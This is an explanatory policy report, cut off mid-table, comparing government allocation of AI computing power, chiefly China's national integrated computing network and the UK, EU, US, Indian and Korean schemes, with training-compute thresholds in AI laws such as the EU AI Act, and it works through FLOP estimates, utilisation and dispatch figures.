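# Compute as a policy lever: national computing-power allocation compared with training-compute thresholds in AI law

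## What is computing power, and why do governments act on it?

Computing power, or compute, means the chips that train and run artificial intelligence models, and the calculations those chips perform. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. To train the model, developers feed it text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the parameters so that it predicts slightly better. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

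Governments act on computing power in two ways. Some run allocation schemes, in which they build computing centres, connect existing ones, subsidise access or decide who gets access first. These schemes influence who can develop AI at all. Others set a training-compute threshold in law. If training a model takes more than that number of calculations, its developer has duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Both policies are called compute governance, but they use different units, which causes much of the confusion between them.

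### Capacity and totals

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the work that went into training a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Governments that build computing centres usually announce their speed, often in PFLOPS (10^15 operations per second), whereas threshold laws use the total FLOP spent on training a model.

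The terms are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" is normally a plural, meaning floating-point operations, while "FLOPS" is normally a rate, meaning floating-point operations per second. Even careful institutions confuse the two. *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries, refers to the "number of mathematical operations" that training requires but then defines it as operations per second.

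Multiplying a machine's speed by its running time gives the total number of operations it performs. A machine that sustains one PFLOPS for a full day performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would take one machine about 116,000 days. Chips run faster at lower numerical precision, so two centres with the same announced speed may differ a lot in what they can do.

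### Estimating what a training run used

Outsiders rarely see a developer's logs. They can still make a fair estimate from two numbers that developers of open models often publish, using the formula

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The reasoning comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 2N operations. Working out how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again, another 4N. That makes 6N per token, and the run repeats it for D tokens.

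Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta disclosed so much about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Llama Team reports the same total, but it may well have used the same formula, so the match may not be independent confirmation. The total is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the threshold of 10^26 in the American state laws. Small models use far less compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the formula to a range of open models and puts Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24.

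The formula leaves out the extra work of relating each token to the ones before it, which is minor for short texts but grows with longer ones. It also has to be adjusted for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. For those, *UberWeb* counts only the parameters active per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time is treated as if it had 40 billion. Deciding what belongs in the total is harder. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase on general text, and omit test runs and later refinement. The AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

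A second method starts from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they actually deliver, and the time they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes both methods. The Commission's own guidelines include a worked example of each, which the trade news site PPC Land reproduced in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In the first, 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches 6ND. In the second, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip give 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This assumes that each chip delivers about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly half its rated speed.

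### From chips to days

Half is a little high for a very large run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports configurations in which each chip delivered 380 to 430 trillion operations per second, or 38 to 43% of its maximum. The rest goes unused while chips wait, mostly for data from other chips. So 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation are reasonable round numbers for hardware of that generation.

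On those numbers, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second. They take 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten times as long to reach 10^26.

| Chips | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 | 2,900 (about 8 years) |
| 10,000 | 29 | 290 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 29 |

These figures are best cases because chips fail, and faulty chips account for 148 of the interruptions the Llama Team lists. Newer chips are faster, which shortens every figure. The table still shows why the two policies often affect different people. A university group that wins a month on 1,000 publicly funded chips will use about 10^24 FLOP. That is enough for a text-generating model to meet the 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model in the Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land quotes, but it is a tenth of the 10^25 at which the European Union presumes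 that its additional duties for the most advanced models apply. A company that owns 100,000 chips can pass 10^25 in about three days without applying to a public scheme.

Computing capacity sets an upper limit on what someone could have trained, but it doesn't show whether they used the chips over a given month to train one model, train fifty small ones, or answer customers' questions.

### Training and inference

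Inference is the use of a model after training, such as to answer questions. It takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Training takes 6ND operations, where D is the number of training tokens, so total inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or about 47 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. Popular services reach that point. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload.

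Laws count the compute used in training partly because a training run can be found. Training a leading model takes a large cluster in one place or a few. A single copy of the finished model runs on a modest number of chips almost anywhere, and anyone who obtains the parameters, by download or theft, can run it out of sight. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on deployment alone would miss the most serious cases, such as a stolen model in the hands of a criminal group.

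The other reason is that more training compute has tended to produce more capable models. Kaplan and colleagues measured a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, and found that it is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, when the developer balances model size and data well. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Loss is not the same as ability, but small reductions in loss have gone along with large changes in what models can do. Smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could hardly add or multiply, and the skill appeared at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a nearly right answer as wrong.

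Developers have acted on the pattern by training models with more compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more on ever larger clusters. Researchers now dispute whether training compute still tracks capability. Erben and colleagues, among others, find that newer training methods have weakened the link.

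### Why chips give governments a handle

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than any of these.

Computing power is detectable. By their figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and occupies an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. But a satellite image of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are computing.

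Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. While one job occupies the chip, no other job can use it. By contrast, once someone publishes data or algorithms, anyone can copy them for free and no authority can recall them.

Compute is also quantifiable, in the sense that inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Skill has no such unit.

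Finally, the supply of computing power depends on a few firms. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. That year, Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors. A government that can influence any of these firms can influence much of the world's supply.

The paper rates each input on the four properties. Compute scores "high" on all four, and no other input scores "high" on any. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and several of the authors worked at OpenAI, which has a stake in how governments regulate compute. The last property also describes the market at one moment, and new suppliers could change it. Still, the basic contrast between a physical object and a file is hard to dispute.

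The paper notes in a footnote that "quantifiable" can refer to hardware, as in how many chips a centre has and how fast they run, or to a model, as in how many operations went into training it. This matters for comparing the two policies because an allocation scheme needs the hardware figure, while a threshold needs the model figure. A government can set a threshold without owning, tracking or controlling any chips.

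### Visibility, allocation, enforcement

Sastry and colleagues group the possible policy uses of compute into three categories: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means learning who is developing advanced AI, for example by requiring cloud companies to report very large training jobs or by keeping a register of chips. Allocation means changing who has computing power, either by providing it, as with subsidised time for universities, or by withholding it, as with American controls on chip exports to China. Enforcement means using compute to make people follow rules, by cutting off an offender's access or, more speculatively, by building chips that cannot join a large cluster without permission. Sastry and colleagues call the hardware ideas unproven and warn that monitoring and central control could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

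Allocation schemes grow mostly out of economic worries. The OECD found in 2023 that no country had adequate data on its AI computing capacity or a targeted plan for it, and that private firms had a growing lead over universities and public institutes in access to the best machines. Governments also worry about depending on foreign data centres, whose owners can raise prices or yield to political pressure. Governments could instead give researchers grants to spend on what they need most, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that many economists prefer cash to help in kind. The shortage of chips is a partial justification for allocating computing time directly. By their account, even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders, so a grant would not buy much computing power, especially for a university.

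Thresholds address a narrower problem, helping regulators pick out the few models that deserve close attention before anyone knows what they can do. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, and outsiders can check it to some extent. It also rises with cost, so students and small firms fall below the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend aiming the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny and does not claim that it cleanly separates dangerous models from safe ones.

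An allocation scheme affects who has computing capacity, while a threshold determines what duties a developer has after using it. Of the three uses, a threshold mainly serves visibility. It takes no chips away, and a developer may train a model of any size if it meets the duties that follow. An allocation scheme creates no general duty to test models for danger, although a government could make testing a condition of the computing time it gives out.

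A government can both allocate computing power and set training-compute thresholds. The European Union funds shared supercomputers through a joint undertaking, EuroHPC, and has a threshold in its AI Act. South Korea likewise supports domestic computing capacity and has a threshold in its AI rules. In the United States, a federal programme, the National AI Research Resource, offers computing time to researchers, while the thresholds now in law come from the states. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American threshold, at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. China relies mainly on allocation, through a national network of computing centres, though *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that policy circles there have also discussed thresholds.

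## How does China pool, monitor and dispatch computing power?

China's government wants customers anywhere in the country to be able to rent spare computing power from data centres anywhere else, as though it all came from one supplier. Officials call the project the national integrated computing power network. Telecom operators, cloud companies, local governments and research institutes retain ownership of the data centres. The state steers where new ones go, promotes fast cable links between them, collects data on how busy they are, and is developing software to send jobs to centres with spare capacity. In Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), a long report on the network, Gao Wen, director of the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, says that using computing power should be as convenient as using electricity. Computing power is less interchangeable than electricity, however, because a program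 written for one company's chips may not run on another's.

### From "East Data, West Computing" to the 2026 plans

The project began because most customers are in the east, where land and electricity are expensive, while the west has plenty of both but few customers. Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* cites a China Mobile manager as saying that data centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan in the regions around Beijing and Shanghai. At those prices, moving a 25-megawatt cluster of 20,000 H100s to Inner Mongolia would save roughly 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year.

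In February 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", which set up eight national hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. Four hubs serve areas of heavy demand: the region around Beijing, the region around Shanghai, the southern coastal cities around Shenzhen and Hong Kong, and the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Officials have since added three areas where they plan data centres and power supply together, and they now call the full arrangement "8+10+3".

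At first the policy was mostly about where to build. In October 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies also addressed moving jobs between centres. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a target of 300 EFLOPS (300,000 PFLOPS) of computing capacity by 2025, with 35% of it suited to AI. The ministries were tentative about scheduling, encouraging "all parties" to explore a multi-level system and proposing common identifiers for computing resources and pilot platforms in the provinces. The same year the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's main planning agency, issued implementation opinions with other ministries on coordinating computing resources across regions. SESEC's *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards*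 (2026), from a European office that follows Chinese standards, identifies those opinions as the policy basis for the technical rules now being drafted.

MIIT followed with an interconnection plan in May 2025, and in February 2026 it invited applications to build the nodes. As etnet's *【ＡＩ】工信部：建設國家算力互聯互通節點，構建國家算力體系* (2026) reports, regional nodes will register, connect, dispatch and monitor computing resources. Sector nodes will do similar work for a single industry on commercial terms and connect to the regional nodes. A company that builds a node needs registered capital of at least 50 million yuan. The operator needs a clean record for the past three years and, unless it is a public institution, a telecom licence.

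The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026 and running to 2030, made the network part of national planning. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), highlights the plan's support for very large AI clusters, government purchases of computing services, compute leasing and lower costs for small firms. In April the Politburo listed computing among "six networks", alongside water, power, communications, urban pipelines and logistics.

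China's leaders addressed computing power three more times in the autumn, but added little detail. On 11 September the State Council, China's cabinet, discussed the network at an executive meeting. *国务院常务会议解读｜国务院常务会议研究算力网建设有关工作* (Liu, 2026) reports that the meeting called for sensible siting, orderly construction, better monitoring and dispatch, and a larger role for the market. In October the party's Central Committee and the State Council published a general document with 19 measures on "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for advanced industry. etnet's *《中國要聞》中共中央、國務院印發「關於發展新質生產力的意見」，首要加強原創性顛覆性科技創新* quotes its line on strengthening the efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国发文推动新质生产力 盲目投资造成重大损失将追责* reports that officials will be held accountable for heavy losses from blind investment. A week later Xi Jinping visited the Inner Mongolia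 hub and warned against disorderly expansion.

The third document, dated 17 November, is a roadmap to 2030 for the communications network. The official text in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《新一代通信网建设实施方案》印发* (2026) deals mainly with 5G and 6G, fibre and satellites, but also calls for internet exchange centres to connect computing resources to one another. Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks* lists further computing measures, including clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips and links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second between hubs and areas of high demand. The roadmap also includes a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources. This platform, which would join the data centres into a single network, had yet to be established nearly five years after the launch.

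### One job, from registration to bill

In January 2026, China's national standards committee for data began work on twelve standards that together cover almost every step in renting out computing power, from the owner's registration to the customer's bill. An example of such a rental is a small Shanghai company using 1,000 idle AI chips in a Gansu data centre for a month to train a model. SESEC lists the standards' titles, which fall roughly into the following groups.

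| Stage | Draft national standards |
|---|---|
| Joining the pool | Pooling of AI computing resources; network connection; evaluation of nodes; security protection |
| Metering | Measurement of computing power and efficiency; share of green electricity |
| Monitoring | Monitoring interface; guidelines for the monitoring and scheduling platform |
| Matching | Operating services and transaction matching |
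| Dispatch | Management and scheduling of resources; capacity of the public transmission channel |
| Billing | Measurement and billing of computing power |

In April 2026 more than 60 experts met in Beijing to review two of the drafts, on pooling and network connection. China Mobile's research institute helped lead the drafting, so one of the largest sellers of computing power is also helping to write the rules for the pool. The letter Z in each project number marks a guidance document, which is not binding in the Chinese system. But SESEC warns European firms that they will have to comply to enter the market, and that may prove right in practice if platforms or public buyers refuse to deal with anyone who ignores the documents.

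**Registration.** Under the February notice, the Gansu data centre's regional node first registers an identifier for the centre's 1,000 chips. If a platform in Shanghai and one in Gansu both offer these chips, the identifier lets them see that the chips are the same and avoid selling them twice.

**Metering.** The centre and its customers then need a common measure of computing power, and rated speed is a poor one. At 40% utilisation, a chip's rated speed is two and a half times the speed at which it does useful work, and the gap widens if the customer's software is poorly suited to the chip. This is presumably why the committee is drafting one standard for computing power and efficiency and another for measurement and billing.

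**Monitoring.** The centre reports its condition to the national platform through a standard interface. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports from the test platform at the Pengcheng Laboratory, where a screen shows computing resources across the country in real time. It cites Deng Qing, who runs the laboratory's work on the network, as saying that scheduling depends on data about distribution, workload and utilisation. These data do not show what model the chips are training.

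**Matching.** Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told Wang and Wu that each task has to go to a site that suits its urgency, budget and chip requirements. Remote surgery needs a response within milliseconds, so the computing has to happen nearby. Training a large model can wait in a queue and run a thousand kilometres away, so the Shanghai company's job is a good candidate for Gansu. The process is not fully automatic. At a data centre near Chengdu, Xinhua saw a technology firm's urgent request for training capacity arrive on the system, and staff then found a match for it.

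Dispatching a company's job requires moving its data to the chips. A training set of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line carries in about 13 hours, a small delay for a job that lasts a month. Getting the company's software to run on unfamiliar hardware may take much longer. Network conditions matter more for quick jobs. China Mobile's Hubei branch reports delays of one millisecond within a city, five across the province and ten from Wuhan to the national hubs.

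Customers pay for computing capacity or, increasingly, for the result. In April 2026, Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said that providers were moving from renting out resources to completing tasks (CGTN, 2026). Xinhua mentions "computing banks", "computing supermarkets" and packages of tokens, which work like a mobile phone plan. Charging by the token shifts the risk of slow chips from the customer to the seller, because a customer who rents chips by the hour pays more when the work takes longer.

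### Vouchers and the supercomputing internet

A city or province can lower computing costs with compute vouchers, which are subsidies that recipients can spend only on computing power. Xie Chunhua, who runs a one-person software company in Yichang, Hubei, told Xinhua that the local start-up centre had helped him apply for provincial and municipal vouchers, and that these had greatly reduced his computing costs. The centre also gives him access to computing power on request. This is one recipient's account, reported by the state news agency, and it doesn't show what he would have done without the subsidy.

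Dispatch gives customers access to more computing power, whereas vouchers give them more money to spend on it without adding chips. When chips are scarce, part of the subsidy may raise prices and end up with the data centres. A city could also work against the national pool by letting firms spend its vouchers only in its own data centres, which would take work away from cheaper ones in the west.

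China also has a national supercomputing internet, a separate platform that connects supercomputers and AI data centres. Its main node, in Zhengzhou, began trial operation in February 2026 and has since opened formally. Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026) reports that the node offers more than 100,000 AI chips, schedules resources and matches suppliers with customers. According to Wu (2026), the whole platform pools more than 250,000 AI chips and 3.5 million ordinary processor cores.

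The supercomputing internet and the national network overlap. Cao Zhiguang, a vice president at the Henan arm of Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, told Xinhua that the Zhengzhou node also connects to the national network's dispatch system. Adding the two systems' published totals could therefore count the same chips twice. The totals are also in different units, chips for the supercomputing internet and operations per second for the national network, and converting between them requires knowing the chip models.

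### Monitored, connected, schedulable

Official announcements use several terms for a data centre's relationship to the national network, and these terms describe very different degrees of control. The national totals and the March figure for connected capacity refer to "intelligent" capacity, meaning capacity suited to AI. The number of facilities and the figure for schedulable capacity refer to computing in general and may include ordinary machines.

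| Date | Total capacity | Monitored or connected | Schedulable |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.59 million PFLOPS | 1,129 facilities | 110,000 PFLOPS |
| End of March 2026 | 1.88 million PFLOPS | 1.37 million PFLOPS | – |

The 2025 row comes from the National Data Administration's annual report, as cited by Global Times (2026), and the 2026 row comes from figures CGTN published.

A monitored facility sends data about itself to the platform. The platform's operators can see that the facility exists and how heavily its owner uses it.

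CGTN reports that a monitoring and dispatch platform has connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72% of China's total AI capacity. "Connected" here seems to mean only "monitored", since Wang and Wu give the same quantity and percentage as the capacity "incorporated into the monitoring system". The 72% is therefore a measure of how much capacity the government can monitor, not how much it can direct.

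Schedulable capacity, meaning capacity to which the platform can send outside jobs, was 110,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. If all of it was AI capacity, it was about 7% of the national total, and the owners of the other 93% decided for themselves what to run. Xinhua reports that a single industrial park under construction in Qingyang, Gansu, will hold 108,000 PFLOPS, almost as much as the entire schedulable pool. CGTN's account of the March figures includes no update for schedulable capacity, so the jump from 1,129 facilities to 72% of capacity is no evidence that dispatch grew.

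A low schedulable share is not necessarily a failure, because an owner whose chips are busy has nothing to offer, and a cloud company that keeps its own data centres full has little to gain from a national platform. The Chengdu operator advertises about 10,000 PFLOPS of "free" and "schedulable" capacity in one figure, which suggests that "schedulable" can mean spare. NDRC spokesperson Li Chao acknowledged in June 2026 that the technology and mechanisms for monitoring and dispatch still needed breakthroughs (Liu, 2026, *全国一体化算力网加快建设*).

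All these numbers are rated speeds and come from the bodies that promote the network. The total of 1.88 million PFLOPS equals the rated output of roughly 1.9 million H100s, but it combines many kinds of chip, and the useful work they do may be far lower. The 2023 action plan's target for AI capacity works out at 105,000 PFLOPS by 2025, and the official figure at the end of 2025 was fifteen times as high. China did build quickly, and the March 2026 total was 2.5 times that of a year earlier, but a change of unit probably accounts for a good part of the gap. CGTN's figures count 16-bit operations, which AI chips perform much faster than 32-bit ones, so a target set in 32-bit operations would look far smaller for the same hardware.

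### Idle and misplaced data centres

Both officials and outside analysts think China has wasted computing capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without regard to the local grid, readiness for AI or demand. Xinhua describes the result as a mass of "computing islands" with incompatible standards. In the October issue of *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, the network scientist Liu Yunjie wrote that China needed to use more of its green computing capacity in the west. The Chinese politics newsletter Ginger River Review translated the article.

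How much capacity stands idle is much harder to establish, because the available percentages measure different things.

The 2023 action plan asked for closer examination of new projects in areas where less than 50% of data-centre racks have equipment in them. The English translation calls this share the "availability rate", but the Chinese term refers to whether equipment is installed, so racks of switched-off servers count towards it.

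Schaefer cites a state-backed research institute for a "cloud utilization rate" of about 28% in China, against roughly 60% in the United States. She attributes the gap to state firms and government agencies running their own machines. Her explanation makes more sense if the rate measures how much computing organisations do in the cloud than if it measures how busy the servers are. The figure supports her point about fragmentation, since many small installations tend to use chips less efficiently than a large cloud provider does, but it does not show that 72% of computing capacity is idle.

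Cao told Xinhua that shifting work between centres and smoothing out peaks had raised utilisation across the network from under 50% to full load. Cao's company runs the node and so has an interest in the claim. "Full load" may also mean only that every chip has a job assigned to it. A fully booked chip can still run at less than half its rated speed, as Meta's did in training Llama 3.1. Rising demand could also explain the increase. China's daily token use passed 140 trillion in March 2026, more than a thousand times the level two years earlier, and growth on that scale would fill many empty data centres even without dispatch. To separate the effects of dispatch and demand, researchers would have to compare similar centres inside and outside the scheduling system over the same months.

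The government can claim more confidently that AI capacity is concentrated, since more than 80% of it is now in the eight hubs. But the hubs include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, so this share does not show that computing has moved west. Inner Mongolia had 297,000 PFLOPS of AI capacity in May 2026, about a seventh of the national total.

Dispatch can help with only some causes of idleness. It can bring work to a working data centre that has too few customers nearby, but a centre whose chips are obsolete or too difficult for customers to program will stay empty however good its connection is.

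### Scarce chips and long cables

Schaefer argues that American export controls pushed China towards getting more from the hardware it already has, because the state can do little to speed up the engineering of better chips but can reorganise its data centres. Liu Yunjie, writing from within China, makes a similar argument. He writes that China faces a technology blockade and cannot copy the West's reliance on ever better chips, so it should make up for the weakness of individual sites by pooling many of them.

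The chip shortage was probably not the original reason for "East Data, West Computing". The government launched the programme in February 2022, eight months before the first sweeping American controls on AI chips, and putting data centres where electricity is cheap was reason enough for it. The shortage seems to have changed what officials expect from the network, which now also serves to compensate for chips that China cannot buy.

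The pooled capacity is a poor substitute for a single large cluster when training the largest models. If all 110,000 PFLOPS of schedulable capacity were in one building and ran at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, in under three days. But the capacity is spread across different chips in different places, and a large training run needs its chips to work in step. If a group has 500 fast chips and 500 that run at half the speed, and each gets the same share of the work, the fast ones finish early and wait. The group then performs like 1,000 slow chips, wasting a third of its capacity. Engineers can give the faster chips more to do, but they then have to make different manufacturers' software work together and ensure that the chips round numbers in compatible ways.

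Even a data centre with only one kind of Chinese chip can struggle. Shi Tianhui, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Qingcheng Jizhi, says in UDN's *陸官方力推算力網 市場訂單爆發、客戶買單意願高* that domestic hardware is hard to use and inefficient. He says open-source software runs on Nvidia's chips within days, while many buyers of Chinese machines cannot get them to run well. Suppliers quoted in the same article see strong demand for help with such problems, so they have a commercial interest in this account. But Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang implied something similar in May 2026, when he urged that domestic hardware and software move from "usable" to "highly effective", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026).

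The network between sites is the other constraint. Liu Yunjie cites experiments on traditional networks in which transmission efficiency halved when more than 0.5% of data packets were lost, and fell almost to zero when losses exceeded 1%. He also reports that in Chinese tests, training large models across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single-site cluster.

That percentage is relative to the single site. If a cluster in one building gets useful work out of 40% of its rated speed, the divided one gets about 39%, which would still be an excellent result. The distance itself is not the main difficulty, since a signal crosses 2,000 kilometres of fibre in about 10 milliseconds. The volume of data is. In the most common way of dividing a run, each site trains on different text, and after every step the sites exchange their corrections to all the model's parameters.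 For a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, that comes to

4.05 × 10^11 × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

A 400-gigabit link takes about 16 seconds to carry that much. At 40% utilisation, 16,384 chips need only about 6 seconds to process a step of 16 million tokens, so they would spend more time idle than computing. An 800-gigabit link still takes 8 seconds. For a model of eight billion parameters, the exchange takes a third of a second at 400 gigabits, which nearly eliminates the delay.

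Engineers can work around this by compressing the corrections, exchanging them less often, sending them while the next step is under way, or using many lines at once. The 98% figure is therefore believable, but a small model on a dedicated line would reach it far more easily than a frontier model on shared cables. The result supports long-distance training in principle, but it does not show that a developer could assemble a frontier cluster from the national platform's spare capacity.

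Officials are improving the network links to the hubs. By the end of 2025 China had 145 trunk cables around the hubs, and the delay from every province to the eight hubs was within 20 milliseconds. Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* reports that MIIT expects coverage of city networks with one-millisecond access to computing to pass 75% by 2028. Delays that short matter for driverless cars and factory control, but hardly at all for training. Much of the network therefore serves people who use AI models and small developers such as the company in Shanghai, whose job fits inside one data centre.

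### A plan or a market?

Schaefer reads the Five-Year Plan's call for orderly construction as a return of central authority over where capacity gets built. By contrast, Li Chao of the NDRC said at the June 2026 news conference that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, and that the commission would coordinate and provide policy guidance (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*).

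What officials have done supports Schaefer on siting. The central government chose the hubs, the 2023 action plan called for extra scrutiny of projects in areas with empty racks, and since October 2026 local officials have had reason to fear the consequences of a failed investment. The NDRC has the better case on how finished data centres are used. Owners sell most of their capacity on their own terms, the sector nodes will operate commercially, and the state could schedule at most about 7% of AI capacity at the last count. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Schaefer is writing about where data centres are built, and the NDRC can still let companies largely decide who uses them.

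New state spending could shift that balance. In mid-2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan (roughly $290 billion) on data centres over five years. According to HK01's summary of the report, *彭博︰內地擬斥2萬億人民幣建數據中心 8成晶片用華為擠走Nvidia*, state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, and government bonds would cover much of the cost. With the power grid included, the total could reach 5 trillion yuan. The talks were at an early stage, and neither the commission nor the companies responded to Bloomberg. The report is compatible with Xinhua's estimate that direct investment will be on the order of a trillion yuan or more.

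If the plan goes ahead, the state will own far more of the capacity it wants to schedule and will need less cooperation from private firms. The plan would also commit much of the network to domestic chips that customers still find difficult to use. The 2 trillion yuan excludes what Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies spend on their own data centres. The planners aim to link the country's facilities by 2028, but Bloomberg reported that it was still unclear how the network would work with the private data centres.

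## How do other governments give out computing power?

China's planners want a platform that sends each job to whichever data centre has room. Other governments mostly take applications. A researcher or company asks for a number of GPU-hours, and officials or reviewers approve all, some or none of them. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip. India, the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States and South Korea all run such schemes, but they differ in who owns the chips and what the user pays.

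| Scheme | Size in chips | Owner | Who may apply | Who decides, and how | Price to the user | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 45,000 offered by suppliers (June 2026) | 15 private suppliers | Start-ups, small firms, researchers, students, public bodies | IndiaAI, part of the IT ministry; extra review for large requests | About ₹65 an hour on average, ₹92 for an H100 | No resale |
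| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia and 1,024 Intel, plus newer machines | Publicly funded, at two universities | UK researchers and firms | The research funder UKRI and the ministry; peer review for some larger awards | Free | Work and benefits in the UK; deadlines for using the hours |
| EU AI Factories | About 24,000 in the largest machine; gigafactories of about 100,000 planned | EuroHPC and member states | Organisations in participating countries | EuroHPC and member states, which share out the time | Free for research | Companies publish their results |
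| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | Equivalent of about 5,000 H100s (2025) | Federal agencies and corporate donors | Researchers, teachers, students, non-profits, small firms | Federal agencies, on research merit | Free | Vary by agency |
| South Korea | About 13,000 bought in 2025; up to 50,000 planned | The state, with three cloud firms running them | Universities, firms, teams building national models | Science ministry, by competition | Well below market rates | Repeated evaluation of the model teams |

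The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calls such programmes public compute. Its report *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) sorts them into four types: general-purpose state supercomputers, state machines built for AI, networks of smaller data centres, and subsidies for renting from private suppliers. Governments have also begun to reserve capacity for a few chosen companies, which they can do no matter who owns the machines.

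### State machines and free hours

In the first method, the state pays for a supercomputer and gives out time on it the way it gives out research grants, as the UK does with its AI Research Resource. The first stage cost £250 million and centred on two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*). The government has promised more than £1 billion to make the programme twenty times larger by 2030. The OECD's policy database lists 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI and 1,024 Intel ones in Dawn.

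Applicants choose a route according to how much computing power they need. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes, and a government unit called Sovereign AI offers a fourth. The table converts each route's limit into training compute, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

| Route | Open to | Most hours per project | Roughly equal to | Training compute |
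|---|---|---|---|---|
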